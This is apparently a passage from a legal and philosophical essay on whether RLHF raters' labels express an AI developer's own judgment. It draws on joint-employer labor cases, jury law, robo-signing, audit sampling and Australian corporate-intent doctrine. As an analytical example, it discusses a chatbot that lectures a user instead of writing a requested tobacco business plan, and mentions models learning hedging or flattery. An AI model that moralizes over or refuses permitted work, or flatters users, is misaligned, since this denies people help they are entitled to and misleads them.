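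A complaint to the NLRB is only an allegation, but the agency had already considered a similar question about another group of Google's contractors, who worked on YouTube Music through the outsourcing company Cognizant. Google denied that it controlled their terms of employment. In 2023, an NLRB official found that it controlled enough of them to be a joint employer, meaning that it shared an employer's duties with Cognizant. The Board ruled in 2024 that both companies had unlawfully refused to bargain with the workers' union. In 2025, a federal appeals court found the dispute moot because Google's contract with Cognizant had ended, and it threw out the Board's decision without ruling on whether Google had been an employer. The case is also only a rough guide to how the agency might treat raters, because these workers were not training a model with their judgments.

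A developer can consistently say that a vendor employs the raters and that their labels express the developer's own judgment, though this may seem to claim the benefits of control without the duties. Its position would be that it decided what counts as a good answer, while the vendor decided the pay and the shifts. The two claims are compatible because legal tests serve different purposes. Labor law determines who has to bargain over wages and hours, and copyright law determines who can sell a work, but neither determines whose opinion the work expresses. CCNV directed Reid closely enough to get the sculpture it wanted and still wasn't his employer.

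This reply is correct about the law, but a developer can't describe the same facts differently to suit each test. If it tells a labor agency that raters use their own judgment without direction from the company, it denies the delegation argument's premise about instructions. If it tells the public that it trained the raters, corrected them and dismissed those who disagreed with its researchers, it describes the kind of supervision that can make a company an employer.

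Some of the facts that make labels a good guide to the developer's intent also suggest that the raters are employees. A developer that tells raters to prefer accurate summaries is specifying a result, as CCNV did when it insisted that the sculpture include a shopping cart. But OpenAI told its 2020 raters how to do the work when it had them write down their reading of each summary before they saw the post. Courts give particular weight to control over the manner and means of the work when deciding whether someone is an employee.

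A developer that wants to avoid employing its raters therefore has a reason to supervise them less. It could give the guidelines to a vendor, accept the finished labels and stay out of the chat room. That might strengthen its position before a labor agency, but the labels would probably match the developer's judgment less often. The vendor could supervise the raters closely, but the developer would then depend on the vendor to understand what the developer wanted, as OpenAI depended on Scale in 2019.

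### Agency laundering

A developer can also mislead people about its control to avoid blame. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham introduced the term "agency laundering" in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). Someone launders their agency by handing an action to a technology or process and letting it keep others from demanding an explanation when things go wrong. Their examples include Facebook's automated suggestions for targeting advertisements and software that assesses how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Relying on such a system is laundering only when someone uses it to hide their own responsibility for the result.

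Coyne extends the idea to human raters and suggests "responsibility laundering" as another possible name. The risk arises from what Coyne calls misattribution, when a developer's public account of its raters' role doesn't match how it used them. The developer might say that it trusted independent experts or deferred to representatives of the public, even though it had selected and corrected the raters to reproduce its own views.

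Suppose a developer's staff dislike tobacco companies. They reject every applicant who prefers the business plan, train the remaining raters with examples that favor the ethical questions, and discard labels that go the other way. When customers complain that the chatbot lectures them, the developer replies that a diverse panel of independent reviewers found the plan harmful. But the developer had made sure that the reviewers would choose the questions, so its reply directs the complaint at people who had no real say.

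Anthropic's 2022 team wasn't laundering, because its account of the freedom it gave raters largely matched its practice. A developer that tells the truth about giving raters freedom isn't laundering even if the result is bad, although people can still blame it for giving them that freedom. Naming another company as the employer doesn't by itself make Google's statement about GlobalLogic laundering. It would be laundering if Google had made the decisions that the raters objected to and used GlobalLogic's name to avoid answering for them, but the statement alone doesn't establish that.

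A developer that makes the delegation argument avoids laundering, but it can still mislead customers if it says that its labels express its considered values when its raters guessed, disagreed or followed their own taste. Customers would then credit the company with a position that nobody there had thought through. According to Coyne, developers might want to make such a claim because they have a reputational interest, and perhaps a free speech interest, in how their models talk to users. This interest supports the extension model, particularly for matters of style. It gives a developer a good reason to make its raters' labels reflect its own view of how the model should talk, but it doesn't show that the labels do reflect that view.

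## Juries: a verdict the court adopts but does not write

The jury is probably the closest legal counterpart to a developer's raters. Jurors, like raters, are there to judge, unlike a sales manager who signs contracts for a company. A court also does the three things the delegation argument relies on: it selects the jurors, instructs them and gives their verdict the force of a judgment. If these steps made the verdict the judge's own opinion, a defender of the argument could argue that labels become the developer's opinion in the same way.

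### From jury selection to judgment

American federal courts try civil disputes, such as a patient's claim against a surgeon, under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under Rule 47, the judge questions prospective jurors or lets the lawyers do it. The judge excludes people who can't be impartial, and each side can usually strike three more without giving a reason.

The jurors then hear witnesses and arguments from both sides. Under Rule 51, the lawyers can request instructions on the law and object to those the judge proposes. The judge might tell the jurors that the surgeon is liable only if a competent surgeon would have taken more care and the lack of care injured the patient. The jurors decide whether both conditions are met.

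Jurors discuss the case in private. According to Crushendo's *Rule 48*, a study aid that reprints the rule, their verdict must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise, and at least six jurors must return it. If either side asks, the judge must poll the jurors one by one. If the poll shows they don't all agree, the judge can send them back for more discussion or order a new trial. When the verdict simply favors one side, the court clerk normally enters judgment under Rule 58 without waiting for the judge's direction.

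The losing party can ask the judge to overturn the verdict. Under Rule 50 (reproduced in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 50*), the judge may do this only if the evidence gave a reasonable jury no legally sufficient basis for the verdict. Under Rule 59, the judge can order a new trial, for example because the verdict goes against the weight of the evidence. CALI's *Exercise Nine*, a teaching text, calls this a lesser power. The judge can weigh the evidence personally when using it, but another jury then normally decides the case.

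Rule 606(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a party from attacking a verdict with jurors' testimony about what they said or thought while deliberating. Jurors may still testify that improper information or pressure reached them from outside, or that someone entered the wrong verdict on the form. In 2017 the Supreme Court added an exception for criminal cases in which a juror clearly relied on racial stereotypes to convict. The rule protects frank discussion and lets disputes end, but it also leaves courts enforcing verdicts without learning the jurors' reasons. Raters' labels usually come without reasons too, so a developer that wants raters to apply its view should ask for their reasons, as OpenAI's researchers did when they talked through disagreements with their first summarization raters.

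### Bushell's Case

English judges once punished jurors for verdicts they disliked. In 1670 William Penn, the Quaker who later founded Pennsylvania, and William Mead stood trial in London for an unlawful assembly of about 300 people in the street. The jurors insisted on acquitting them. *Bushell's Case 6 State Trials 999 (1670)*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the jurors as having endured three days of starvation. The court fined each juror 40 marks for ignoring the evidence and the judge's direction on the law, and jailed them until they paid. According to *Jurors v. Judges in Later Stuart England* (1986), one historian names four who refused to pay: Edward Bushell, John Hammond, Charles Milson and John Baily. Bushell obtained a writ of habeas corpus, which requires a jailer to justify holding a prisoner.

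Chief Justice John Vaughan's opinion, reprinted in Howell's State Trials as the *Case of the Imprisonment of Edward Bushell*, explains why the fine was unlawful. The trial court had reported that the evidence against Penn and Mead was "full and manifest" without saying what it was. Vaughan refused to take the trial court's word, because he and his fellow judges had to draw their own inferences. The jurors had done nothing punishable unless the evidence was clear to them, even if it was clear to the trial judges. He wrote that two honest people can draw opposite conclusions from the same testimony, just as two judges can from the same law.

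The charge of disobeying the judge's direction also failed. If a judge could settle the facts, apply the law and order the jurors to agree or be fined, the jury would be only a "troublesome delay". A proper direction is hypothetical. The judge tells the jurors which side should win if they find one set of facts and which if they find another, but leaves the finding to them. Rater guidelines often have this form, as when a developer tells raters to choose the more helpful reply unless it is much more harmful.

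Vaughan also argued that jurors came from the neighborhood and might know things about the case that the judge didn't. This no longer applies, because modern jurors have to decide on the evidence presented in court. His other main reason, which does not depend on local knowledge, was that nobody can see with another person's eye or reach a conclusion with another person's understanding. A juror who gives the right verdict without being convinced of it has therefore broken the oath, at least in conscience.

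In Coyne's extension model, in contrast, a rater is supposed to answer as the designers would. Raters can do this, since people often predict a colleague's opinion correctly without sharing it. But a rater who does it well is judging in a way that Vaughan thought a juror must not.

Bushell went free, and judges lost the power to fine jurors for their verdicts. *Early Friends' Experience with Juries*, a history of Quaker trials, quotes a passage saying that public opinion was already coming to accept punishment only for corrupt verdicts before Vaughan's ruling. Judges could still punish jurors for misconduct, such as leaving the jury room or accepting evidence privately. Vaughan called the duty to avoid such misconduct "ministerial" and the verdict itself "judicial". A developer could make the same distinction by dismissing raters who don't read the replies but keeping those who read them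 carefully and disagree with the developer.

### What a judge accepts by letting a verdict stand

Bushell's Case protects jurors from punishment, but modern judges can set aside some civil verdicts. Suppose the judge in the surgeon's trial thinks the surgeon was careful, but accepts that a reasonable person could disagree. If the jury finds for the patient, the judge can't overturn the verdict under Rule 50. Unless there are grounds for a new trial, the surgeon has to pay, even if the judge still thinks the surgeon should have won.

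A developer that checks its raters' work only for clear mistakes is in a similar position, because it can approve a label as defensible and still prefer the reply the rater rejected.

A developer's response to a label it thinks is wrong shows more about how it views the raters' role. A developer that sends the pair to another rater acts like a judge who orders a new trial, while one that replaces the label with its own treats the raters' work as a draft of its own judgment, as it should under the extension model.

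A defender could object that the relevant opinion is the court's, not the judge's, because the court's judgment holds the surgeon liable. The judgment does have that legal effect, but someone predicting how the same judge would decide a similar case without a jury would learn more from the judge's own past decisions than from verdicts the judge had to enforce.

The law can go further and attribute a finding to a court that never made one. Under Rule 49, which appears alongside Justia's *Rule 50*, if the parties do not ask the jury to decide a factual issue and the court makes no finding on it, the law treats the court as having made whatever finding fits its judgment. This allows the judgment to stand without anyone having to believe that the judge considered the issue.

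The comparison with juries therefore supports a developer's authority to use labels it didn't write and may not agree with. But it counts against treating those labels as the developer's intent, because a court can give full effect to a verdict that only the jurors believe.

### How raters differ from jurors

Even raters' claim to authority is weaker than a jury's, because most labeling projects lack the features that lead people to accept jury verdicts they dislike.

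| | Federal civil jury | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| What they hear | Evidence and arguments from both sides | Usually a conversation and some replies, with nobody arguing for either |
| Deliberation | Required | Usually none before choosing |
| Number deciding | At least six, normally unanimous | Often one |
| Removal for disagreement | Not allowed | Part of some projects, including OpenAI's in 2020 |
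| Review | At the losing party's request | At the developer's choice |
| Effect | Decides one dispute | Helps shape replies to many users |

A jury's size makes deliberation more important, because a larger group is less likely to agree at the start. Suppose 60 percent of a large group prefer the tobacco plan and 40 percent prefer the ethical questions. If a court drew six jurors at random from this group, all six would start out agreeing only about 5 percent of the time (0.6⁶ + 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.05). Otherwise they would have to persuade each other, and if they failed, there would be no verdict. A developer that asks a single rater always gets a label, with a 40 percent chance that it reflects the minority's view. Discussion can matter a great deal, as it did for OpenAI's summarization researchers.

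A committee note in Justia's *Rule 48* explains that a judge can't dismiss a juror for refusing to join the others in a unanimous verdict. Developers, by contrast, often screen raters by how well they agree with the developers' own researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Jury selection is more like this screening, because lawyers use their strikes to remove people they expect to disagree with them. But both sides have strikes, and neither is the court that will enforce the verdict.

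The losing party in a trial knows which verdict to challenge. An entrepreneur who asks an AI model for a tobacco business plan and gets a lecture can complain to the developer, but can't find the raters' labels that led to the lecture and ask for a new decision.

The last row of the table may matter most. CALI warns that juries free to ignore the law would treat people in similar positions differently. Even careful juries can disagree about similar facts, but each verdict settles only one dispute. A label affects people whose requests no rater saw. Thousands of other labels also contribute, so one label usually has little influence on any one reply, and it resembles a vote on a general policy more than a verdict. The right to decide a dispute between a patient and a surgeon wouldn't give a jury the right to write the rules for every hospital.

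### Juries made of predictions

Before ChatGPT was released, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea of a jury to software that detects toxic online comments. Such software usually learns from the majority or average of people's ratings, so it tends to reproduce the view of the largest group without showing who disagreed. The dataset contained 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 by five annotators from a pool of 17,280. If a rating of 1 or more counted as toxic, annotators disagreed with each other 35.9 percent of the time.

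Gordon and colleagues built a model that predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. It works rather like a film recommender, combining the comment's text with the person's earlier ratings and details such as gender, race and politics. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for every annotator, was off by 0.90. A version given the annotators' demographic groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so people's ratings depended on more than their demographics.

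The user fills twelve seats by specifying, for example, six women and six men. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings in each, and takes the median of the 100 averages. None of the "jurors" reads the new comment or talks to the others. Gordon and colleagues say they borrowed only two features of real juries, a group that votes and some way of selecting its members.

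To see which juries people would choose, they recruited 18 moderators of online communities and analyzed the juries that 16 of them composed. On average, these had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original data would imply. The moderators' juries reversed the standard classifier's decision on an average of 13.6 percent of comments. Annotators disagreed on these comments 46.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.2 percent for the rest.

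Gordon and colleagues attribute these reversals to the greater diversity of the juries. But the comparison changed both the prediction method and the jury. The new method predicted average ratings better even when the annotators were the same, so it would probably have reversed some decisions without any change in jury membership. Running the new method with a jury that matched the original annotators would have separated the two effects.

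### Whether choosing the jury makes the verdict one's own

The jury's composition can decide a case. Suppose the model predicts that members of one group would rate a comment 0.8 on average and members of another would rate it 1.3. With six seats each, the jury's average is 1.05, and the comment counts as toxic. If the second group loses two seats to the first, the average falls to about 0.97 and the comment stays up. The system can search for the smallest change in composition that would reverse a decision. Gordon and colleagues offer this as a way to explain decisions, but someone could also use it to get the answer they wanted.

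Whoever chooses the jury is responsible for the result in both cases. Gordon and colleagues worry that platforms might blame a jury for unpopular decisions, and insist that organizations remain accountable for what their classifiers do. Whether the result is also the chooser's opinion depends on how they chose the jury.

In an example from the paper, Saanvi, a fictional developer, tries out several juries for her news-sharing site and finds one whose decisions make more sense to her and her community. To the extent that she picked it because it agreed with her, its decisions are evidence of her views, much as a screened rater's labels are evidence of a developer's views. The evidence is strongest for the kinds of comments she tested it on.

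Later, Saanvi and members of her community agree to reserve four of the twelve jury seats for women when a news article concerns women's rights. People can support this rule about who decides without knowing what those women will say. If the jury finds a comment toxic and Saanvi doesn't, she has reason to respect the decision even though she still disagrees with it.

Coyne classes *Jury Learning* under the authority model because the paper is about who should decide. The fit is imperfect, because the system lets one person choose all twelve jurors instead of drawing a random or representative sample of the public. Coyne allows that minorities may deserve more influence than their numbers give them, which could justify some of the moderators' choices. But Gordon and colleagues point out that no single person controls jury selection in an American court. They recommend publishing a jury's composition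 so that others can contest it. They compare this to a Batson challenge, in which one side objects that the other struck a juror for a forbidden reason such as race.

### Whether raters can be independent of the developer that hired them

Coyne calls a mixture of the authority and extension models "flatly inconsistent", because screening and overruling raters takes away their independence. Coyne also considers a more basic objection, that raters can't have independent authority over the designers who set up the process and whom they answer to. Coyne replies that an organization can delegate some of its authority, and can even create a body with authority over the organization. Governments, for example, set up independent agencies to make decisions or to supervise the government itself. Designers could likewise choose the questions and the method for combining answers, then not interfere.

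Juries support this reply. Courts summon jurors, instruct them and can excuse them for good cause, but a judge can't rewrite a verdict merely because he or she disagrees with it. However, this independence comes from rules that the judge didn't write and higher courts enforce. A developer usually writes its own rules and can change them when it dislikes the labels. Leaving raters to their own judgment, as Anthropic did in 2022, is therefore not enough. The developer would also have to commit to following labels it disagreed with, except on grounds it had set out beforehand, and ideally let an outsider enforce that commitment.

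A developer that did all this would have a good case that its raters' decisions were legitimate. Coyne adds that the authority model combines well with the evidence model. He cites the philosopher David Estlund, who thinks people have reason to obey juries both because juries tend to find the truth and because they are randomly selected. Neither reason requires the judge to agree with the verdict. Similarly, a government that creates an independent central bank may think the bank's interest rates are too high. So the more independence a developer gives its raters, the less anyone can infer about the developer's own opinion from their labels.

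A defender might still combine extension and authority by assigning them to different questions, as courts do when the judge states the law and the jury finds the facts. The developer could write the rule that raters should choose the more helpful reply unless it is much more harmful, and let a representative group decide how harmful each reply is. Coyne's objection would no longer apply, because the raters would extend the developer's view when they applied the rule and exercise their own authority when they judged harm.

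A label that records only the preferred reply combines the rater's judgment of harm with the rater's application of the developer's rule, so the developer can't tell whether the rater followed the rule. Vaughan observed that jurors giving an ordinary verdict likewise decide law and fact "complicately", or together. Courts can avoid this by having jurors answer written questions about the facts. Similarly, a developer could have raters score harm separately, and the developer could then apply the rule itself.

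## Labels that no one at the developer reads

A developer often trains a model on so many labels that nobody with authority over the model has seen most of them. Ratifying a judgment normally requires knowing what it is, as a judge who lets a jury's verdict stand knows the verdict. The developer lacks this knowledge of the unreviewed labels, so anyone who wants to count them as its intent needs another argument. They can appeal to the developer's approval of the dataset as a whole, its decision to run the labeling system, or an audit of a sample.

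### How long it would take to read the labels

InstructGPT's raters ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts. Each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons, for a total of between 198,000 and about 1.19 million before Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties. Meta later reported collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, which it released in 2023.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the comparisons within each InstructGPT ranking were closely related. Because of this, the reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the comparisons together, meaning that it learned particular examples instead of general patterns. They then trained on each ranking as a unit, and it would make sense for a reviewer to read each ranking that way too.

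If a reviewer needs ten minutes to read a prompt and its outputs and check the ranking, the 33,000 rankings would take 5,500 hours. That is nearly three years of full-time work for one person, or about six months for a team of five. At two minutes each, Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would take nearly 47,000 hours, or about 24 years for one person.

A large company could afford to have its own staff read the labels, but it would lose much of the time it hired raters to save. One reviewer's opinion also wouldn't settle what the developer thinks, since OpenAI's summarization researchers often disagreed with each other.

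A single contractor labeled most of InstructGPT's comparisons, because more labels would have cost more. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that having several people label the same examples could have shown where raters disagreed. Without those extra labels, a developer can't save money by reading only the disputed cases, because it can't tell which ones they are. The researchers generally told raters to skip tasks that required expertise they lacked, but raters sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak, so even the rater hadn't read the original words.

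Outsiders can't tell how many labels developers review now. Chalkidis surveyed documents for six model families, up to those for GPT-5 in August 2025, and looked at whether each developer had filtered its human preference data, for instance by having staff review it. The developers gave few details about filtering. Some may read a large share of their labels without saying so.

### Signing documents without reading them

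Courts have dealt with people who approved documents in bulk without reading them. The practice, known as "robo-signing", became a national scandal in the United States in 2010. In many states, a lender has to sue before it can take a borrower's house. It can win without a trial if the important facts aren't in dispute, and it usually supports its case with an affidavit in which an employee swears that they know about the loan and the missed payments.

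Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the loan company GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month. At that rate, a 40-hour week left him at most about a minute for each. He checked the amounts owed, but he didn't read the rest of the affidavits or look at the attached documents, and he didn't sign in front of the notary who certified his signature.

One of Stephan's affidavits helped the mortgage company Fannie Mae win a ruling against Nicolle Bradbury, a homeowner in Maine. After he testified, the trial judge withdrew the ruling, found that the affidavit was submitted in bad faith, and ordered Fannie Mae to pay some of Bradbury's legal costs. Maine's highest court upheld this decision in 2011. It called the practice reprehensible but agreed with the trial judge that Fannie Mae was not in contempt of court.

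Stephan's affidavit was worthless as testimony because he didn't know whether it was true, so the judges did not need to find that his figures were wrong. New York's chief judge responded to the scandal by requiring lenders' lawyers to confirm that the papers were accurate and to name the employee who had reviewed them. In 2012, five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, which included new standards for affidavits.

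A label that no one at the developer has read may well match the developer's judgment, but a manager's signature on the dataset is no evidence that it does, because the manager could have signed the same form if the labels had been reversed.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged claims where the treatment didn't match a list of approved diagnoses, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report. Patients sued in California, arguing that their insurance plans entitled them to a decision by a doctor. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

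One person could approve all 33,000 of InstructGPT's rankings in 11 hours by spending 1.2 seconds on each. The developer could then truthfully say that a member of staff had approved every ranking, but it would know no more about what the rankings contained than before.

Stephan swore that he knew certain facts, and Cigna's patients say the company owed them a review, but a developer normally makes no sworn statement about its labels and has promised nobody that its staff will read them. Training on unread labels is therefore not misconduct in itself, and the penalties in the foreclosure cases are a poor guide to what a developer should pay. The comparison with Stephan and Cigna is relevant only if the developer claims that the labels express its own judgment of the outputs, because it is then claiming to have judged outputs it hasn't looked at.

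### What an audit can show

Instead of reading every ranking, a developer can read a random sample. Suppose its reviewers read 300 of the 33,000 rankings, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each, and find none of them objectionable. If a share p of all the rankings were objectionable, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − p)^300, which is 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of the rankings are objectionable.

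This is valuable, but a limit of 1 percent still allows up to 330 objectionable rankings among the 33,000, and the developer doesn't know which ones they are or what they contain. Reducing the limit to 0.1 percent would require reading about 3,000 rankings, which would take 500 hours, and finding none objectionable. Even then, the data could contain 33 objectionable rankings.

Reviewers are also unlikely to find no objectionable rankings in a sample unless they use a lenient standard. In OpenAI's summarization work, researchers and raters disagreed on roughly a quarter of individual comparisons, and a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 comparisons. Reviewers who objected to every choice they wouldn't have made would therefore object to nearly every ranking. They would probably have to ask whether each ranking was defensible, and the developer may not agree with a ranking that its reviewers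 call defensible. If they found 15 objectionable rankings out of 300, the estimated rate would be 5 percent, with a margin of about 3 to 8 percent, or about 900 to 2,700 objectionable rankings in the whole dataset.

A defender can reply that case-level intent includes the view a developer would reach on reflection, and that a good audit makes it likely that the developer would accept any given ranking. This is right, and such an audit is probably the best evidence a developer can have about labels it hasn't read. But a high probability of accepting each ranking doesn't mean the developer would accept them all. This is an instance of the lottery paradox, in which it is reasonable to expect any particular ticket in a large lottery to lose, but not to expect them all to lose. Similarly, a developer can expect to agree with the tobacco label, whichever reply the rater chose, while being sure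 that it would reject some labels in the dataset.

As with Anthropic's labels, this evidence doesn't depend on delegation, because a clean sample of 300 would justify the same confidence in rankings bought from a stranger.

Random samples often miss problems in rare kinds of request. Suppose 66 of the 33,000 rankings concern legal but harmful businesses, such as tobacco companies. A random sample of 300 has about a 55 percent chance of including none of them. Reading all 66 would take only 11 hours, so a developer that worries about such requests should look for them directly, and it could use raters' notes to find them. When InstructGPT's raters evaluated the finished models, they answered eleven yes-or-no questions about each output, including whether it gave harmful advice and whether it expressed a moral judgment. A reviewer who read every output with a moral judgment would probably find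 a lecture about tobacco. But a direct search only works for problems that someone at the developer has thought of.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

An audit that counts objectionable labels treats them all as equally bad, but their effect on a model depends heavily on whether raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that 80 percent of raters who followed the developer's guidelines carefully would choose the tobacco business plan and 20 percent would choose the ethical questions. Now suppose that raters are tired and click the wrong button 10 percent of the time. The share of labels favoring the plan becomes

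0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The plan still wins by 74 to 26. In general, if each label flips with probability e, a share p becomes e + p(1 − 2e), which stays above one half if p was above one half and e is below it. Random mistakes that happen less than half the time therefore weaken a preference without reversing it, as long as there are enough labels for chance to average out.

Mistakes that raters share can change which response the reward model scores higher. Suppose nobody clicks the wrong button, but 70 percent of the raters dislike tobacco companies so much that they always choose the questions. The other 30 percent still choose as the guidelines require. The plan then gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percent of the labels, so a reward model that fits the choices exactly will score the questions higher. The table compares random and shared mistakes, assuming that tobacco requests make up 1 percent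 of the dataset, that the random mistakes affect all of it, and that each label comes from a separate comparison.

| | Careful raters | Random mistakes | Shared dislike of tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels favoring the plan | 80% | 74% | 24% |
| Plan's lead in reward score | 1.39 | 1.05 | −1.15 |
| Chance that two raters agree on the pair | 68% | 62% | 64% |
| Share of the whole dataset that changes | 0% | 10% | 0.56% |

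The shared dislike changes only about half a percent of the dataset but reverses the model's preference on every request of this kind. The random mistakes change about 18 times as many labels and leave the model with the right preference. A developer that chose the dataset with fewer mistakes would therefore get the model with the wrong preference on these requests.

Ordinary quality checks would have trouble catching the shared mistake. A random audit of 300 labels would miss it about one time in five, and would otherwise usually find one or two bad labels that look like isolated slips. Having a second person label each pair wouldn't help much either, because the second rater probably dislikes tobacco too, and the rate at which raters agree is almost the same for both kinds of mistake.

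The example is simpler than real training. A reward model also learns from related requests, so sensible labels on breweries and casinos might raise its score for the tobacco plan again. The raters' dislike of tobacco could also lower its scores for brewery plans. The outcome depends on which requests the model represents as similar, and nobody can tell that from the labels.

InstructGPT's hedging may have come from a shared mistake of this kind. Ouyang and colleagues thought they could greatly reduce the problem by having people search for inputs that made the model behave badly, then adding labels for those cases to the training data. This is a sensible way to find shared mistakes, because a habit that is hard to notice in scattered labels can become obvious in a model that has learned it. But the developer then forms its view from the model's behavior, without reading the original labels.

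A developer may also choose not to follow the majority of its raters. Ouyang and colleagues write that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, it may be better to give more weight to raters from that group than to follow the average preference. If the developer takes this view, the majority's labels on such texts can conflict with what it wants even when they are careful and consistent.

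### Adopting a procedure and adopting its results

A defender can argue that someone who adopts a procedure adopts whatever it produces, regardless of how many labels match the developer's judgment. A firm with 10,000 employees calculates their pay by computer, and no manager looks at each payslip, but it would be odd to say that the firm didn't intend to pay a particular employee her salary. On this view, a developer that sets up a labeling process and trains on the results intends each label, even if nobody there reads it.

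In the payroll example, the firm intends the payment because it has already decided what the employee should earn. Her contract states her salary, and the software works out what she is owed. If a software fault causes her to be paid ten times as much, the firm will call this a mistake and ask for the money back. When the firm adopted the procedure, it intended only the results that the procedure was supposed to produce.

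In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished pure from imperfect procedural justice. A fair bet is an example of the first, since it has no correct result apart from the one it produces. Criminal trials belong to the second kind, because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and even a trial that follows every rule can convict an innocent person. Someone who adopts a procedure of the first kind has no ground for calling its result wrong, but someone who adopts one of the second kind can think a particular result is a mistake and still accept the procedure.

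Labeling could belong to either kind. If a developer wants its chatbot's jokes to suit its raters' sense of humor, and has no other standard, the joke the raters prefer is the right one. The developer then has a deferring intent, and the raters' choices fulfil it. But a developer that writes guidelines about tobacco, tests raters against its researchers' answers and removes bad labels has a standard of its own, so its procedure is more like a trial.

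To audit labels, a developer needs a standard other than its raters' choices, as Anthropic did when it tested its reward model. A developer that audits its labels therefore can't also say that it wants whatever its raters choose. It has to admit that its procedure can produce labels it would reject, and that it probably hasn't read some of them.

### Corporate intent in the systems a company runs

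The most developed argument for attributing unread results to a company comes from Australian law. Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, proposed the theory of "systems intentionality". Bant (2025) argues in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* that a company has no natural mind, so its intentions exist in its systems of conduct, policies and practices. Under this theory, courts should examine how the company's systems work instead of searching for a director or manager whose thoughts can count as the company's.

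Bant compares a company to a cook who follows a recipe. Anyone watching the cook make a cake can tell that the cook intends to bake one. That intention is the same if a helper beats the eggs, even if the helper does it correctly by accident or out of spite. Similarly, an employee's private thoughts often don't affect what the company intends, as long as the employee carries out the step the system requires. Bant also thinks it is fair to presume that a company knows the critical features of its own systems unless the company proves otherwise.

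Bant's theory suits the delegation argument better than the older legal theories do. A developer's labeling operation is plainly a system, with guidelines, entrance tests, pay rates, a training method and rules about how many people label each pair. The developer can intend to make its model more helpful through this system even if no manager has read any labels. The theory also covers automated parts, so the reward model could be one of the system's steps. It counts omissions too, so a developer that decides not to check its labels has made a choice about how its system works.

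The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, supported the theory in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which sold online vocational courses. The government paid the fees and recorded them, plus a 20 percent loan fee, as the student's debt. The College paid recruiters a commission for signing up students, and it knew that some of them enrolled people who didn't understand what they owed or couldn't do the course. At first, the College had two safeguards: its staff telephoned new students, generally 48 hours after receiving their forms, and withdrew students who couldn't be reached, weren't taking part or seemed unsuitable. Around half of the students therefore left before the College could claim their fees.

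Recruiters disliked these checks and started taking students to other colleges. In September 2015, the College stopped making the calls, let recruiters arrange for students to ring in instead, and stopped withdrawing inactive students. Its income rose sharply. The consumer regulator sued, and the High Court upheld a finding that the College had acted unconscionably, meaning against the law's standards of fair dealing. In 2025, the trial judge ordered the College to pay A$20 million for this conduct.

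Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems, and that systems are inherently purposive. It is less certain how many of the other judges accepted this reasoning. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporting it, and describes Justice Edelman as developing a related approach in separate reasons. With Gordon, they would be a majority of the seven judges who heard the case. But Bant calls the support of Steward and Beech-Jones arguable. The case concerned a consumer-protection law, although Bant points out that Gordon and Edelman expressed their approach in general terms.

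Gordon and Edelman may disagree about how a practice becomes part of a company's system. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people, while Gordon allowed that a system can develop organically as a practice. If raters gradually came to prefer long answers, and their supervisors noticed and did nothing, a developer could say under Edelman's wording that nobody senior had authorized the preference. Under Gordon's, the habit might have become part of how the developer trains its models. Bant favors the broader view, because companies could otherwise plead ignorance of practices they had long tolerated.

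### Results a company did not foresee

The delegation argument works only if systems intentionality covers labels that the developer didn't foresee and would reject. The College's case doesn't establish that. In the penalty judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Productivity Partners Pty Ltd*, Stewart (2025) declared that the College knew of a real risk that recruiters would behave unethically, and that this risk "regularly materialised". The College had built its safeguards because of that risk and removed them to increase enrolments. It may not have known which students had been misled, but it knew the kind of thing that would happen to them.

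If a developer's researchers learn that raters reward hedged answers, and they keep training on the same kind of labels without correcting for this, they have accepted the hedging as a consequence of their system. The case that they have accepted a preference is much weaker if it is, for example, a dislike of tobacco that the raters share, which affects half a percent of the labels and which nobody has noticed.

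A developer may know about a risk without intending it. Edelman accepted that the College might not have wanted its recruiters to mislead anyone as an end in itself, but found that it had chosen unsuitable enrolments as a means of making money. The College earned more because those students stayed on its books. A developer usually gains nothing from a mistaken label. In 2020, OpenAI knowingly accepted wrong labels as a side effect of collecting more data, and those labels did nothing to improve its model. A developer would be much more like the College if it learned that flattery kept customers coming back and went on rewarding flattery for that reason.

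The same litigation shows that a company can intend a system without adopting everything its agents do within it. The regulator had brought separate claims about five students. For four of them, the appeal court below the High Court held that the recruiters' unconscionable conduct was not the College's own. Stewart explains that once the College learned what had happened to those students, it withdrew them from their courses and cancelled the fees or debts. Nobody appealed against this part of the decision, so the High Court didn't rule on it.

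The case of these four students closely parallels that of labels a developer would throw out if it saw them. The College had set up the system, paid the recruiters and profited from their work in general, yet the court didn't treat what the recruiters did to these students as the College's unconscionable conduct. The deciding factor was how the College responded when it found out. By that reasoning, a developer that discovers the forbidden tobacco label and deletes it has a good case that the label was never its judgment. The parallel isn't exact, since the court was deciding who had broken a consumer law, and other findings against the College about the same students remained in place.

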